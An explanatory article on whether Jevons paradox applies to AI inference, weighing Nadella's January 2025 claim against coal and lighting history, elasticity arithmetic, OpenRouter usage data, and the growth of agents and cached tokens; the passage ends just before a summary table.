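# Jevons paradox in AI: how inference demand responds to falling token prices

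## What did Nadella claim, and when does a cheaper good attract more total spending?

Jevons paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently increases its total consumption. William Stanley Jevons made this argument about British coal in *The Coal Question* in 1865, and it resurfaced in January 2025 as an argument about artificial intelligence. Developers usually pay for each token, a unit of text (often part of a word), that a language model reads or writes. Running a trained model to answer requests, called inference, takes specialised chips in large data centres. If lower token prices lead customers to buy so many more tokens that their total spending rises, the companies building those data centres can answer fears that efficiency will leave the centres half empty.

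People who make this argument tend to conflate the number of tokens customers buy, the money they spend on them, and the compute (the amount of calculation chips perform) used to produce them. Most of the difficulty arises because these three quantities can diverge, though they can also all rise at once.

### The episode of January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, a month after its V3 model. R1 appeared to match o1, OpenAI's model for step-by-step reasoning. Rogelberg (2025), in *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*, compared V3's reported $5.6 million training budget with the $100 million OpenAI spent training GPT-4.

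Frightened investors sold technology shares on Monday 27 January. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, closed nearly 17% down and lost $589 billion of market value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, and Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell more than 10%. Nusca (2025), in *Fortune*, called Nvidia's loss the largest one-day loss by any company in US history.

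Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied the same day, "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that as AI became more efficient and accessible, "we will see its use skyrocket", but wrote nothing about how much customers would spend or how many chips anyone would need.

Nadella went a little further on Microsoft's earnings call two days later. He said he expected "exponentially more demand" as AI gets cheaper, and told an analyst that when token prices fall, people "can consume more" and developers will write more applications (Microsoft, 2025). He added that this was good news for a company that runs data centres, but he still gave no figure for how strongly customers respond to price. On the same call, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said that demand for its AI services exceeded what it could supply. A company with unmet demand can sell any capacity that efficiency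 frees up, at least for a while, even if lower prices would attract few new customers.

The investors who sold had confused savings in training with savings in inference. A developer pays for training once per model, before selling any tokens, but pays for inference with every request. Jevons's mechanism works through the price of each additional unit, so it applies directly to cheap inference. Cheap training lowers token prices only indirectly, by letting more rivals into the market. Philip Hanser, one of the economists in Northeastern University's *What is Jevons Paradox?* (2025), pointed out that DeepSeek had reported its energy savings in training. But the model was also cheap to run. *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025), a commentary from the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center, noted that DeepSeek planned to charge less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged. Token prices did therefore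 fall, although the $5.6 million figure drew most of the attention.

### Coal, and the rebound effect

In the 1860s British writers worried that the country would run out of cheap coal, and optimists replied that better engines would make the supply last longer. Jevons called this "wholly a confusion of ideas" and used the blast furnace as his example. If ironmasters learn to make a ton of iron with less coal, their profits rise and attract new capital. The new furnaces push down the price of iron, buyers want more of it, and eventually the greater number of furnaces burns more coal than the old, wasteful ones did. Jevons conceded that this might not happen within a single trade, but thought that cheap iron would then stimulate other trades that burned coal.

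Jevons reported that Scottish ironworks had cut their coal use per ton of iron by more than two-thirds while their total coal consumption rose tenfold, which implies that they were making at least thirty times as much iron. Steam engines had become at least ten times as efficient in under a century. He remarked that an early engine by Thomas Savery burned hardly any coal because it was too wasteful for anyone to afford to run. On the earnings call, Nadella made nearly the same point about AI models that cost too much to serve.

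But Jevons excluded household coal, about a third of the total, from his claim because he thought a family that burned less in its grate would mostly just save the coal.

Modern economists treat the paradox as an extreme case of an ordinary phenomenon, the rebound effect, in which greater use offsets an efficiency saving. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10. If the owner runs it more and uses 1 of those 10, the rebound is 10%. At 100% nothing is saved, and above 100% total consumption rises. This last case is Jevons paradox, which energy economists also call backfire.

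Researchers have long disagreed about how often rebound exceeds 100%. Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire, but granted that economists poorly understand the effects on the wider economy. Brockway and Sorrell (2021), in *Why ‘rebound effects’ may cut energy savings in half*, reviewed 33 studies. Average rebound was 58% in the 21 that simulate whole economies and 71% in the 12 that use other methods. In six of the 33, rebound was 100% or more. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, gives more weight to a couple of recent models, fitted to or checked against real data, in which rebound is around 100%, but he concludes that there is no definitive estimate.

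Much of this disagreement concerns indirect effects, such as what people do with the money they save or how cheaper energy changes growth. The claim about AI is mainly about the direct effect, which is how many more tokens people buy when tokens get cheaper. For energy, Stern reports that estimates of the direct effect tend to be modest. This is evidence against treating Jevons paradox as a general law, but it is weaker evidence about AI, since most modern research covers things like driving and home heating, which people in rich countries already had plenty of.

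### Elasticity and the three outcomes

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by 1%. (Economists usually write it as a negative number, but a positive one is easier to follow here.) Gillingham and colleagues explain that if the elasticity is 0.5, greater use cancels half of a small efficiency saving, which is a direct rebound of 50%. An elasticity above one therefore means a direct rebound above 100%.

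Suppose customers buy 100 billion tokens a month at $10 per million, spending $1 million. The price then halves to $5, and nothing else changes, including the customers, their incomes and the quality of the model. If the elasticity is constant, the quantity grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the elasticity. Monthly spending is then the new quantity times $5 per million tokens.

| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Total spending | Compute, if each token also needs half as much |
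|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 billion | $707,000 | down 29% |
| 1 | 200 billion | $1 million | unchanged |
| 2 | 400 billion | $2 million | doubled |

Tokens rise in every row because people buy more of a good when it costs less. Nadella's post commits him only to this increase in use. Spending rises only if the elasticity is above one, so token use can grow while total spending falls, and larger price cuts widen the gap. If the price falls by a factor of ten and the elasticity is 0.8, customers buy more than six times as many tokens but spend 37% less.

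The last column shows total compute, the outcome that matters most to a chipmaker, assuming that the price halved because engineers halved the compute used per token and providers passed the whole saving on to customers. Compute then changes by the same proportion as spending, so it also rises only if the elasticity is above one.

Spending on tokens and the compute used to produce them can move in opposite directions if chip rents or the provider's markup changes. Leaving aside a provider's other costs, spending equals the amount of compute used, times the rent per unit of compute, times the provider's markup. If chip rents halve while the compute per token and the markup stay the same, the price of a token halves. At an elasticity of 0.7, customers then buy 62% more tokens, so compute use rises by 62% while spending falls by 19%. If engineers instead halve the compute per token, the provider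 might cut its price by only a quarter and keep the rest of the savings as profit. At an elasticity of 1.5, spending then rises by 15% and compute use falls by 23%.

Nadella's figures include two sources of savings. He told analysts that each generation of hardware had typically given Microsoft more than twice the performance for the price, which lowers the cost of a unit of compute. He also said that software had brought a more than tenfold gain with each generation of models, which mostly lowers the compute needed per token. If one generation of each brought gains of exactly twofold and tenfold, and Microsoft passed both on in full, the price of a token would fall to a twentieth. With an elasticity of one, customers would then use twenty times as many tokens and twice as much compute for the same total spending.

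Outsiders can rarely see the markup on tokens. Microsoft reported a 70% gross margin for its whole cloud business, two points lower than a year earlier, and attributed the drop to its AI build-out, but that business sells much more than tokens.

### Two precedents: coal and light

Jevons's coal figures count tons, so they correspond to compute in AI. Industrial demand for coal was elastic because many potential uses were only slightly too expensive. Cheaper steam power displaced horses, sails and hand labour, and people used cheaper iron to make things that had never been made of iron before. Jevons thought existing uses could grow only so far, since nobody can keep doubling the length of the railways, but that new applications were "of an unlimited character". Price was not the only reason British coal consumption had grown more than eightfold since 1800, because the population had also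 doubled and the country was industrialising. As Fix (2024) points out in *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox*, British coal production peaked in 1913. Britain now mines less coal than it did in 1700.

Artificial light is the better guide to spending because economic historians have data on its price as well as the quantity consumed. Fouquet and Pearson (2015), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, estimate that the real price of light in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while total consumption rose 40,000-fold. These estimates imply that real spending on light grew about thirteenfold. This appears to match the investors' story, in which the price collapses and the market ends up bigger.

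But Britain's population and incomes also grew over those two centuries. Real national income rose well over thirteenfold, and light took a smaller share of it in 2000 than in 1800. Attributing the entire rise in light use to falling prices gives a price elasticity of about 1.3. But if light use would have kept pace with national income at a constant price, falling prices account for a rise of less than 3,000-fold, and the elasticity is below one. On that assumption, spending on light grew because national income grew.

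The assumption is rough. Fouquet (2016), in *Lessons from energy history for climate policy*, finds that British demand for energy services became more responsive to income as the country developed, and later less so. Demand for light kept growing for so long because of a series of new lamps, fuels and networks, and a large stock of unmet wants. Brockway and Sorrell describe how people with cheaper light illuminate bigger areas, more brightly and for longer. An investor in data centres cannot wait two centuries for national income to raise demand, so the elasticity matters more here than the thirteenfold total.

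### What economists made of the analogy in 2025

Few of the economists who commented in 2025 thought the coal example settled the question. *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, a column on the economics blog Digitopoly, substituted AI chips for coal and concluded that using chips more efficiently could plausibly raise or lower demand for them. On that reading, Nadella's advice to investors not to assume that chip sales must fall was sound but modest.

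Richeng Piao of Northeastern University expected cheaper AI to reach schools and small businesses and to increase chip sales and energy use. Hanser said he did not know whether extra use would cancel out DeepSeek's savings. He guessed that it would if AI took over tasks from people but might not if AI only assisted them.

Food shows how the analogy could fail. In NPR's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson notes that farmers became vastly more productive and food became cheaper, but people can only eat so much. Agriculture's share of American workers fell from 40% around 1900 to under 2%. Whether tokens are more like food or like coal in 1865 depends on how many more uses would become worthwhile at a lower price, which has to be determined from usage data.

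The Kent Clark Center commentary was the most sceptical, calling the idea that demand would soar to the extent required "at best, questionable". It also objected that the share prices of the big technology companies rested partly on the hope of monopoly-like returns from AI, whereas DeepSeek's arrival suggested a much more competitive market. In such a market, the gains from rising use can go to customers and leave little for whoever paid for the equipment, as investors in fibre-optic cable learned around 2000.

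## How much does token use rise when the price falls?

Most public evidence on how token buyers respond to price comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models from many companies. Nobody has run the ideal experiment, which would cut the price of every model for some customers, leave it unchanged for others, and compare their token use after a year or two. Researchers have instead compared expensive models with cheap ones, compared sellers of the same model, studied token use during a sale, and tracked token use and prices over time. Their elasticity estimates range from below 0.1 to above 5. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in how well each method separates the effect of price from other causes of token use.

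### Comparing expensive models with cheap ones

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm a16z, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, running to November 2025. It compared how much customers used each model with the model's effective cost, an average over input and output that allows for discounts on repeated input. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. This would mean that price hardly affects use and that spending falls almost as fast as prices.

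Comparing models with different prices can't show how much use would rise if one model's price fell, because better models cost more and also attract more use. Suppose customers buy the same number of tokens from two models, though one costs ten times as much and does harder work. Price would appear to have no effect, yet customers might buy far more tokens from the expensive model if its owner halved the price. Aubakirova and colleagues stress that their data are observational, and they don't present the figure as a causal estimate.

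Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compare different models on the same day and estimate a price elasticity of 0.55, after allowing for speed and for how much text each model can take in. The estimate roughly doubles to 1.08 when they also allow for lasting differences between models.

### One model, several sellers

The second comparison is possible because some developers publish their models' trained weights. Any company with enough chips can download these open models and sell access to them. More than twenty companies sell access to some of the popular ones, often at quite different prices. Buyers get essentially the same model from each seller, so differences in quality mostly don't affect the comparison.

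Demirer and colleagues used 32,539 observations, each covering one seller's tokens for one model on one day. They worried that cheaper sellers might be better in ways their controls missed, such as reliability. Their preferred estimate therefore also accounts for each seller's usual sales of each model and for daily changes in each model's total sales. It gives an elasticity of 1.11 when a seller changes its price relative to competitors selling the same model.

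The estimate is too close to one to settle whether spending rises when the price falls. With a standard error of 0.22, a conventional 95% range runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. Customers also don't make all of these choices themselves. They can let OpenRouter's software pick the seller, and it picks partly on price.

A bigger problem is that 1.11 measures how one seller's token sales respond to that seller's own price. Suppose ten similar companies sell a model, and one cuts its price by 1% and sells 1.11% more tokens. If half of the extra tokens go to customers who switched from the other nine, only the other half is new use. When all ten cut their prices by 1% together, customers have no reason to switch, and total use rises by only about 0.56%.

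In this simple case, the market-wide elasticity equals 1.11 times the share of the extra tokens that is new to the market. It exceeds one only if less than a tenth of the extra tokens comes from competitors, which is hard to believe when the competitors sell an identical product. Buyers can also switch between models, though they do so much more readily within the open or proprietary group than between the two. Demirer and colleagues therefore read their result as evidence against Jevons paradox in the short run. Zhang and Zhang's higher figure of 1.42 comes from a simulation, so it can't replace the missing market-wide estimate.

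Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the long-run response may well be different. Firms take time to decide whether to use language models and for what. A company won't design a new product because one seller cut its price, but it might after prices have fallen by 90% over a year or two. Daily price changes can't capture that kind of response. Demirer and colleagues note that the huge growth in OpenRouter's tokens is consistent with it, but that growth is also consistent with better models and more customers, so it is weak evidence about price. An investor in a data centre that must earn money for years needs the long-run elasticity, which can't be estimated from these data.

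### The GPT-5.6 discounts

A large, sudden price cut avoids some of these problems because customers are almost certain to notice it. OpenAI released three versions of its GPT-5.6 model, Sol, Terra and Luna, on 9 July 2026. From 27 July to 14 August, it sold Terra and Luna at half price through OpenRouter. On 30 July, it also cut their list prices, by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna (Willison, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that the company attributed the cuts to more efficient serving, and that it was under pressure from cheaper Chinese models.

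The two reductions multiplied, so Luna customers paid half of a fifth of the launch price, a 90% discount, and Terra customers got 60% off. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily tokens during the sale with the period from 8 to 26 July. It reports the growth in tokens, which can be used to calculate spending and elasticity.

| Model | Price paid, as a share of launch price | Growth in daily tokens | Implied growth in spending | Implied elasticity |
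|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.1 |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.9 |
| Sol | 100% | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold | – |

(The table treats the full discount as if it had applied for all 19 days. For the first three, customers got only the half-price offer.)

Both elasticities are above one, so spending on each model rose despite the lower prices. Compute use probably rose faster, because the half-price offer did not reduce the compute needed per token. If the permanent list-price cuts exactly matched OpenAI's savings in compute per token, compute use rose 2.8-fold for Luna and 4.5-fold for Terra, in each case twice the factor by which spending rose.

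But the starting point was unusually low. The comparison period began the day before the models came out, so it covers the weeks in which customers were first trying them, and Terra and Luna would probably have gained users at full price too. OpenRouter responds that Sol, which was released the same day and not discounted, barely grew. This is some evidence that the discount increased use, but Sol is an imperfect comparison. It already averaged 71 billion tokens a day before the sale, and some of its users may have switched to Terra and Luna because of the discount, which would slow Sol's growth.

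Price may not explain the whole jump. When the half-price offer ended, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, but daily use of the two models then averaged 1.38 times its level during the sale. The higher price presumably didn't cause that increase, so something else was raising use, and it may have been doing so during the sale too. OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers.

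Of the more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the sale, about 32% used either model in the following six days, and 18% used them at least as much as before. Retention therefore looks poor by customer count, although it looks excellent by token count. Neither count shows what customers do when a price returns to its old level, because the list-price cuts remained after the sale, leaving Luna 80% cheaper than at launch and Terra 20% cheaper. OpenAI also began selling Sol at half price on 17 August, halfway through the six days, which may have drawn some users away.

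Terra and Luna's combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, a gain of 7.1 percentage points. Other companies' models lost 5.3 points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain in share came from other companies. OpenRouter presents this as competitive displacement.

Falling shares alone don't prove that Terra and Luna took work from other models. Even if the two had attracted only new work, every other model's share would have fallen because the total had grown. Token use rose during these weeks at most of the other large model companies, though not at Anthropic. The sale may have created a good deal of new use, or the rivals may have grown less than they otherwise would have. OpenRouter's figures don't distinguish between the two.

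A developer who moves a job from an expensive rival to Luna at a tenth of its launch price raises spending on Luna but lowers total spending on tokens. The two models started at less than 1% of the market, so there was plenty of work to move from other models. Terra's elasticity of 1.9 is the estimate here that most favors Jevons paradox, but it would fall below one across the market if roughly half of the extra tokens came from other models. Luna's elasticity of 1.1 would fall below one if only about a tenth did.

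### Tokens and spending on OpenRouter in 2026

OpenRouter's *Is Jevons Paradox Holding?*, published on 26 November 2026, covers a longer period. According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), paid token use on OpenRouter's platform rose 44-fold between the week of 5 January and the week of 16 November. Spending there rose 7.6-fold, even though the average price paid per token fell by 83%.

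OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell during the year, which is less encouraging for sellers. It was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third, and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November. In the latest four weeks, token use rose 39% from the previous four weeks, while spending was flat.

Flat spending at falling prices implies an elasticity of about one. Token use rose by 39% while spending held steady, so the average price must have fallen by 28%. If the elasticity had been zero, customers would have bought no extra tokens and spending would have dropped by 28%. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, is right that spending has stopped growing but overstates the decline in writing that the elasticity "falls ever closer to zero".

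I would be a mistake, though, to treat any of these readings as the effect of price.

Measured elasticity is the growth in token use divided by the fall in the average price over the same period, whatever caused the growth. Suppose that price has no effect on token use, so the true elasticity is zero, and that use grows by 50% in a quarter because models improve and new customers arrive. If the average price falls by 5% in that quarter, the measured elasticity is nearly 8. If it falls by 30%, the figure is about 1.1.

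More generally, in logarithms, the measured elasticity equals the true elasticity plus an extra term. That term is the growth in token use from other causes divided by the fall in price, so it is very large when prices barely move. As prices fall faster, it shrinks, and the measured elasticity drops towards the true one even if customers haven't changed their behaviour.

Something like this probably happened in 2026. According to EconoTimes, token use and spending moved more closely together earlier in the year, which implies that the average price was falling more slowly then. The drop from 5.5 to 1.2 is therefore poor evidence that customers are becoming less responsive to lower prices, and the 5.5 was poor evidence that they were highly responsive to begin with.

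The same reasoning makes the latest figures somewhat less favorable to the investors' claim. If other causes are still raising token use, the true short-run elasticity is lower than the measured one. Suppose use would have grown by 10% over the latest four weeks at constant prices. The remaining growth then implies an elasticity of about 0.7, so price cuts alone would have reduced spending. The 10% is only an illustration, and part of such growth could be a delayed response to earlier price cuts. Even *Jevons or Bust*, from the investor a16z, says it is "a little hard to tell" whether price is what limits demand.

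The average price per token is also a problem for estimating elasticity, because it depends partly on which models customers choose. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* describes developers moving easy and medium-difficulty work to much cheaper open models, especially Chinese ones. A developer who splits tokens evenly between a model at $10 per million and one at $1 pays $5.50 per million on average. If the developer moves to using the cheaper model for 90% of tokens, the average falls 65% to $1.90, though neither seller has changed its price. Adding a bulk task that suits only the cheaper model also lowers the average, while increasing the number of tokens. The extra use then causes the fall in the average price, whereas elasticity is supposed to measure the effect of price on use.

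In 2025 the mix of models had the opposite effect. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant that year as customers moved to better models, even though the lowest price of a token from a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about 1,000-fold in two years. Calculating OpenRouter's ratio for 2025 would therefore mean dividing by a price change close to zero.

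OpenRouter's series also covers only part of the market. It leaves out free models, subscriptions, purchases made directly from AI companies, resellers, OpenRouter's internal accounts, and customers who use OpenRouter with their own keys from a model's provider. Paid tokens in the series therefore rise when a developer switches from buying directly from OpenAI to buying through OpenRouter, and fall when a customer leaves for a direct contract, even if the customer's total use is unchanged.

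These omissions matter more because customers seem to respond to price differently. OpenRouter found that large enterprises tend to keep the savings when tokens get cheaper, while growing companies whose products are built around AI tend to expand their use, according to CFi.CN's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as disproportionately young companies and start-ups. If enterprises that buy elsewhere behave like those on OpenRouter, the whole market responds less to price than OpenRouter's figures suggest.

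## What else raises token use besides lower prices?

Weekly token use on OpenRouter grew about 19-fold in roughly a year, from 300 billion tokens to just under 6 trillion in late 2025, according to a16z. But Demirer and colleagues found no lasting fall in the average price customers paid during 2025. It stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and fluctuated between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. On those figures, a falling average price can't explain the growth.

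### Which price fell?

The 1,000-fold fall that Demirer and colleagues found was in the fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price of a token from any model that reaches a given benchmark score. Other estimates are lower. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold fall per year.

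Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary partly because they depend on the benchmark, the score, and whether researchers price a token or a correct answer. *The Price of Progress* cites work finding that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.2-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024 competition. A cheaper token saves less if the model needs more tokens to solve the problem.

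Customers mostly didn't see these price cuts on the models they already used. Demirer and colleagues found that proprietary models usually stayed at their launch price. New versions often cost about the same as the ones they replaced, as when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so customers who upgraded got a better model for about the same price. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices halved about every 1.1 years among models costing less than $0.50 per million input tokens, but showed no clear trend among those costing more than $5. The statistical fits are weak, though, and because Du groups models by price, a model whose price falls below $5 drops out of the most expensive group.

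A level average can still hide some response to price. If some customers upgrade to expensive models while others find new bulk uses for cheap ones, the average might not change, even though the second group is buying tokens only because they are cheap. Demirer and colleagues saw hints of this when they tracked use for 20 days before and after major model launches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model, took tokens almost one for one from its predecessor. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the best models, took few tokens from other models, and total use rose as its own use grew. These are only case studies, and other events in the same weeks could have caused the rise.

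Estimates also differ on whether the average price stayed level. a16z, also using OpenRouter data, reports that the price per million tokens fell by about two-thirds between February and late 2025. Demirer and colleagues average input and output prices separately, and they can't see discounts on repeated input. A single blended price falls when customers send more input for each token of output, or when more of their input is discounted. That may explain part of the gap, in which case part of the fall came from a change in what customers bought.

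An economist could reasonably count a better model at the same price as a price cut, which would make the growth in token use in 2025 a response to price. But that growth would then depend on each new model being better than the last, whereas Jevons's argument requires only that the same work get cheaper.

### Users, tasks, tokens and price

Total spending on tokens is the number of users times tasks per user times tokens per task times average price per token. Lower prices can raise any of the first three, but so can other things.

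Suppose that over a year the number of users rises by half, each user runs twice as many tasks, each task takes five times as many tokens, and the price per token falls by 80%. Token use rises 15-fold and spending triples. Dividing the log growth in tokens by the log fall in price gives a measured elasticity of about 1.7. The figures would be the same if advertising had brought in every new user and a software update had made every task use more tokens, with no response to price.

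Company policy can also raise token use. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, describes "tokenmaxxing", in which employees use more AI because companies such as Meta and Amazon reward it. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, then reportedly capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. If the price halves and the cap is still binding, an employee buys twice as many tokens for the same total spending, so the elasticity is exactly one regardless of how many tokens the employee wants.

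### Why reasoning models and agents use so many tokens

The largest recent change has been in the number of tokens used per task. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Providers charge for this text even though the user may never see it, so a short reply can be expensive. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can trade reasoning against model size, since a small model may need a long chain of reasoning to reach an answer that a large one gives at once. A customer who switches to a smaller, cheaper model may then use more tokens without getting any more work done.

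Agents add many more tokens. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor. At each step it reads its instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the files it has opened and the record of everything so far. It then calls a tool, the output is added to the record, and the model reads everything again at the next step.

*(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me* (Diogo, 2026) explains that the cost of an agent session grows roughly with the square of its length, because the agent rereads its whole context at each step. If an agent starts with *c* tokens and each step adds *d* more, then *T* steps read *cT* + *dT*(*T* − 1)/2 tokens. With 10,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 more per step, ten steps read 190,000 tokens, while a hundred steps read 10.9 million, or 57 times as many.

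Agents' mistakes also raise token use, because a failed tool call adds an error message to the context and the agent rereads everything when it retries. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026) describes agents that loop after a failure when they should stop, and others that download irrelevant files. When several agents share a task, the messages between them also use tokens.

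Willison (2026) had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, build a game in a 52-minute session. Codex read 32.5 million tokens of repeated input and 0.7 million of other input, and wrote 148,000 tokens, so it read more than 200 tokens for every one it wrote. The session would have cost $23.28 at list prices, but Willison was using a monthly subscription.

Growth in tokens per task can raise spending even if nobody takes on new tasks. Suppose a model answers a question using 50,000 tokens at $10 per million, for 50 cents. The price then falls by 80%, to $2, and the developer replaces the model with an agent that uses 500,000 tokens on the same question. The task now costs $1. If the price fell because the provider uses 80% less compute per token, the compute per task has also doubled.

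Whether to call this Jevons paradox depends on why the developer switched. Price was probably part of the reason. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, according to Du. At that price, the input for Willison's session would have cost about $1,000, which few people would pay for a raccoon game. But GPT-4 couldn't have built the game at any price, so better models were also necessary. When a use requires both lower prices and better models, there is no good way to say what share of it each one caused.

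The data at least show when agents overtook people. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that agents' share rose from 8% to 76% in a year. Agents can therefore explain much of the growth in 2026 but little of the growth in 2025. Agents and people used the same number of tokens on 6 February 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), a Chinese technology report. By 10 August, agents' token use had risen 14-fold and people's 2.8-fold, so agents accounted for almost nine-tenths of the combined increase.

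OpenRouter estimates these shares by sorting customers' access keys into human, agentic and mixed, using seven signals such as how often a key calls tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. It hasn't published how much weight it gives each signal.

### Cached tokens

Most of an agent's input is text the provider has already processed. The provider can save the results and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. It then bills the repeated text as cached tokens, at a steep discount.

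OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that cached tokens made up just under 90% of agents' tokens in September 2026, compared with about 60% in January. Output, including reasoning, was around 1%. For people it was around 12%, and most of the rest was new input. (A figure of 70% for agents circulated widely in August, but 凤凰网 explains that it was an average across requests. Long requests tend to contain more repeated text, so the cached share of all tokens is higher.)

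A cached token usually costs a tenth as much as new input on the leading American models, and a twentieth on some of the newest. OpenRouter gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which costs $2 per million tokens for new input, $0.20 for cached input, and $10 for output. A million typical agent tokens cost about $0.51, compared with $2.08 without caching.

The discount changes the earlier example a great deal. If 90% of the agent's 500,000 tokens are cached, at a tenth of the $2 price, the task costs 19 cents instead of $1. The developer uses ten times as many tokens as before and pays 62% less. (This ignores the higher price of output.)

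Caching also lowers the average price paid, even if no seller cuts prices. On the Sonnet 5 price list, a million agent tokens would cost about $1.00 with January's cached share and a little over half that with September's. The shift in use from people to agents lowers the average further. If a person's tokens are 60% new input, 28% cached and 12% output, a million of them cost about $2.46, almost five times as much as a million agent tokens with September's cached share. In late September, agents on OpenRouter used seven times as many tokens as people, but at these prices they would spend only about one and a half times as much.

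When agents spread for reasons unrelated to price, they therefore distort elasticities calculated from average prices, just as a move to cheaper models does.

Cheap cached tokens probably encourage some extra use, because they weaken the incentive to keep an agent's reading short. In August 2026, researchers at GitHub published a prototype that shortens documents agents read repeatedly. Shortening a document costs about $2 and saves a tenth of a cent per reading at full price, so it pays for itself after 2,000 readings. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* calculates that it would take 20,000 readings if every one were cached at a tenth of the price. In that case, most developers would sensibly leave the document long.

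Compute may rise even less than spending. Diogo argues that rereading is a developer's largest cost in running an agent, but costs the provider "close to nothing". This slightly overstates the case because the provider has to store the saved results and keep them ready in fast memory, but reuse does avoid most of the original calculation. If agents' token use had grown tenfold between January and September, with the cached share rising from 60% to 87%, the number of tokens that providers had to process from scratch would have grown only a little more than threefold.

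### What do token totals count?

Google's totals are the most quoted evidence that demand for tokens is rising fast. In May 2025 it announced that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, about 50 times as many as a year earlier. a16z reports that the monthly figure had reached 1.3 quadrillion by November. The total doubled between the first and second quarters but grew only 33% between the second and third.

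Google's token total covers all of its products, including free ones. Someone who reads an AI summary above their search results pays nothing for it and may not have asked for it, so price can't have influenced their choice. Lower costs may well have influenced Google's decision to offer the summary, since cheaper inference makes it affordable to add AI to products with billions of users. That would be the kind of response to efficiency that Jevons described, and it uses real compute, but no customer pays for the tokens.

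Token totals also combine tokens with very different prices. In *Model release exhaustion*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz finds that six models accounted for 80% of volume on OpenRouter in one week of August 2026, at an average of $0.50 per million tokens. Claude Fable 5, one of the best models then on sale, cost $20 per million, 40 times as much. Models also differ in size, so some use more compute per token than others.

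OpenRouter's totals cover only about 1% of the world's inference, according to SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*. A single popular application can therefore affect the trend in those totals. In one week of August, a program called Hermes Agent used nearly as many tokens as the other 49 tracked applications combined.

### The analysts' estimates

Several investors and consultants have argued that lower token prices are already raising total spending. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called the trend "Jevons paradox in action". Rogelberg reports that Slok based this on an index compiled by the data company Silicon Data, in which token prices have fallen by more than 90% since 2023 and spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026.

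The two figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate even a crude elasticity. Slok links the two trends by suggesting that companies respond to cheap tokens by running more agents and automating more work. That explanation is plausible, but spending would also have risen if agents had simply become useful enough to buy.

The consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew 5.5-fold, which implies that spending rose 2.75-fold. Bain's analysts mostly point to causes other than lower prices. They say that companies felt compelled to upgrade to better models, and that each query took more tokens as agents tackled harder work.

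Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, uses data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and tracks its customers' spending. Token use rose 11.1-fold and spending rose 4.7-fold. He writes that the price fell by 43%, and he states an elasticity of 4.3% more tokens for each 1% price cut.

Tunguz's arithmetic is wrong. If spending rose 4.7-fold on 11.1 times as many tokens, the average price fell by 58%, to 42% of its starting level. He seems to have treated the 42% as the size of the fall. The correct ratio is about 2.8. His figure of 6.8 for OpenRouter has a similar problem, since a 50-fold rise in tokens and a 21-fold rise in spending give a ratio of about 4.5.

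The table puts these comparisons on the same footing, with the ratio calculated in logarithms.

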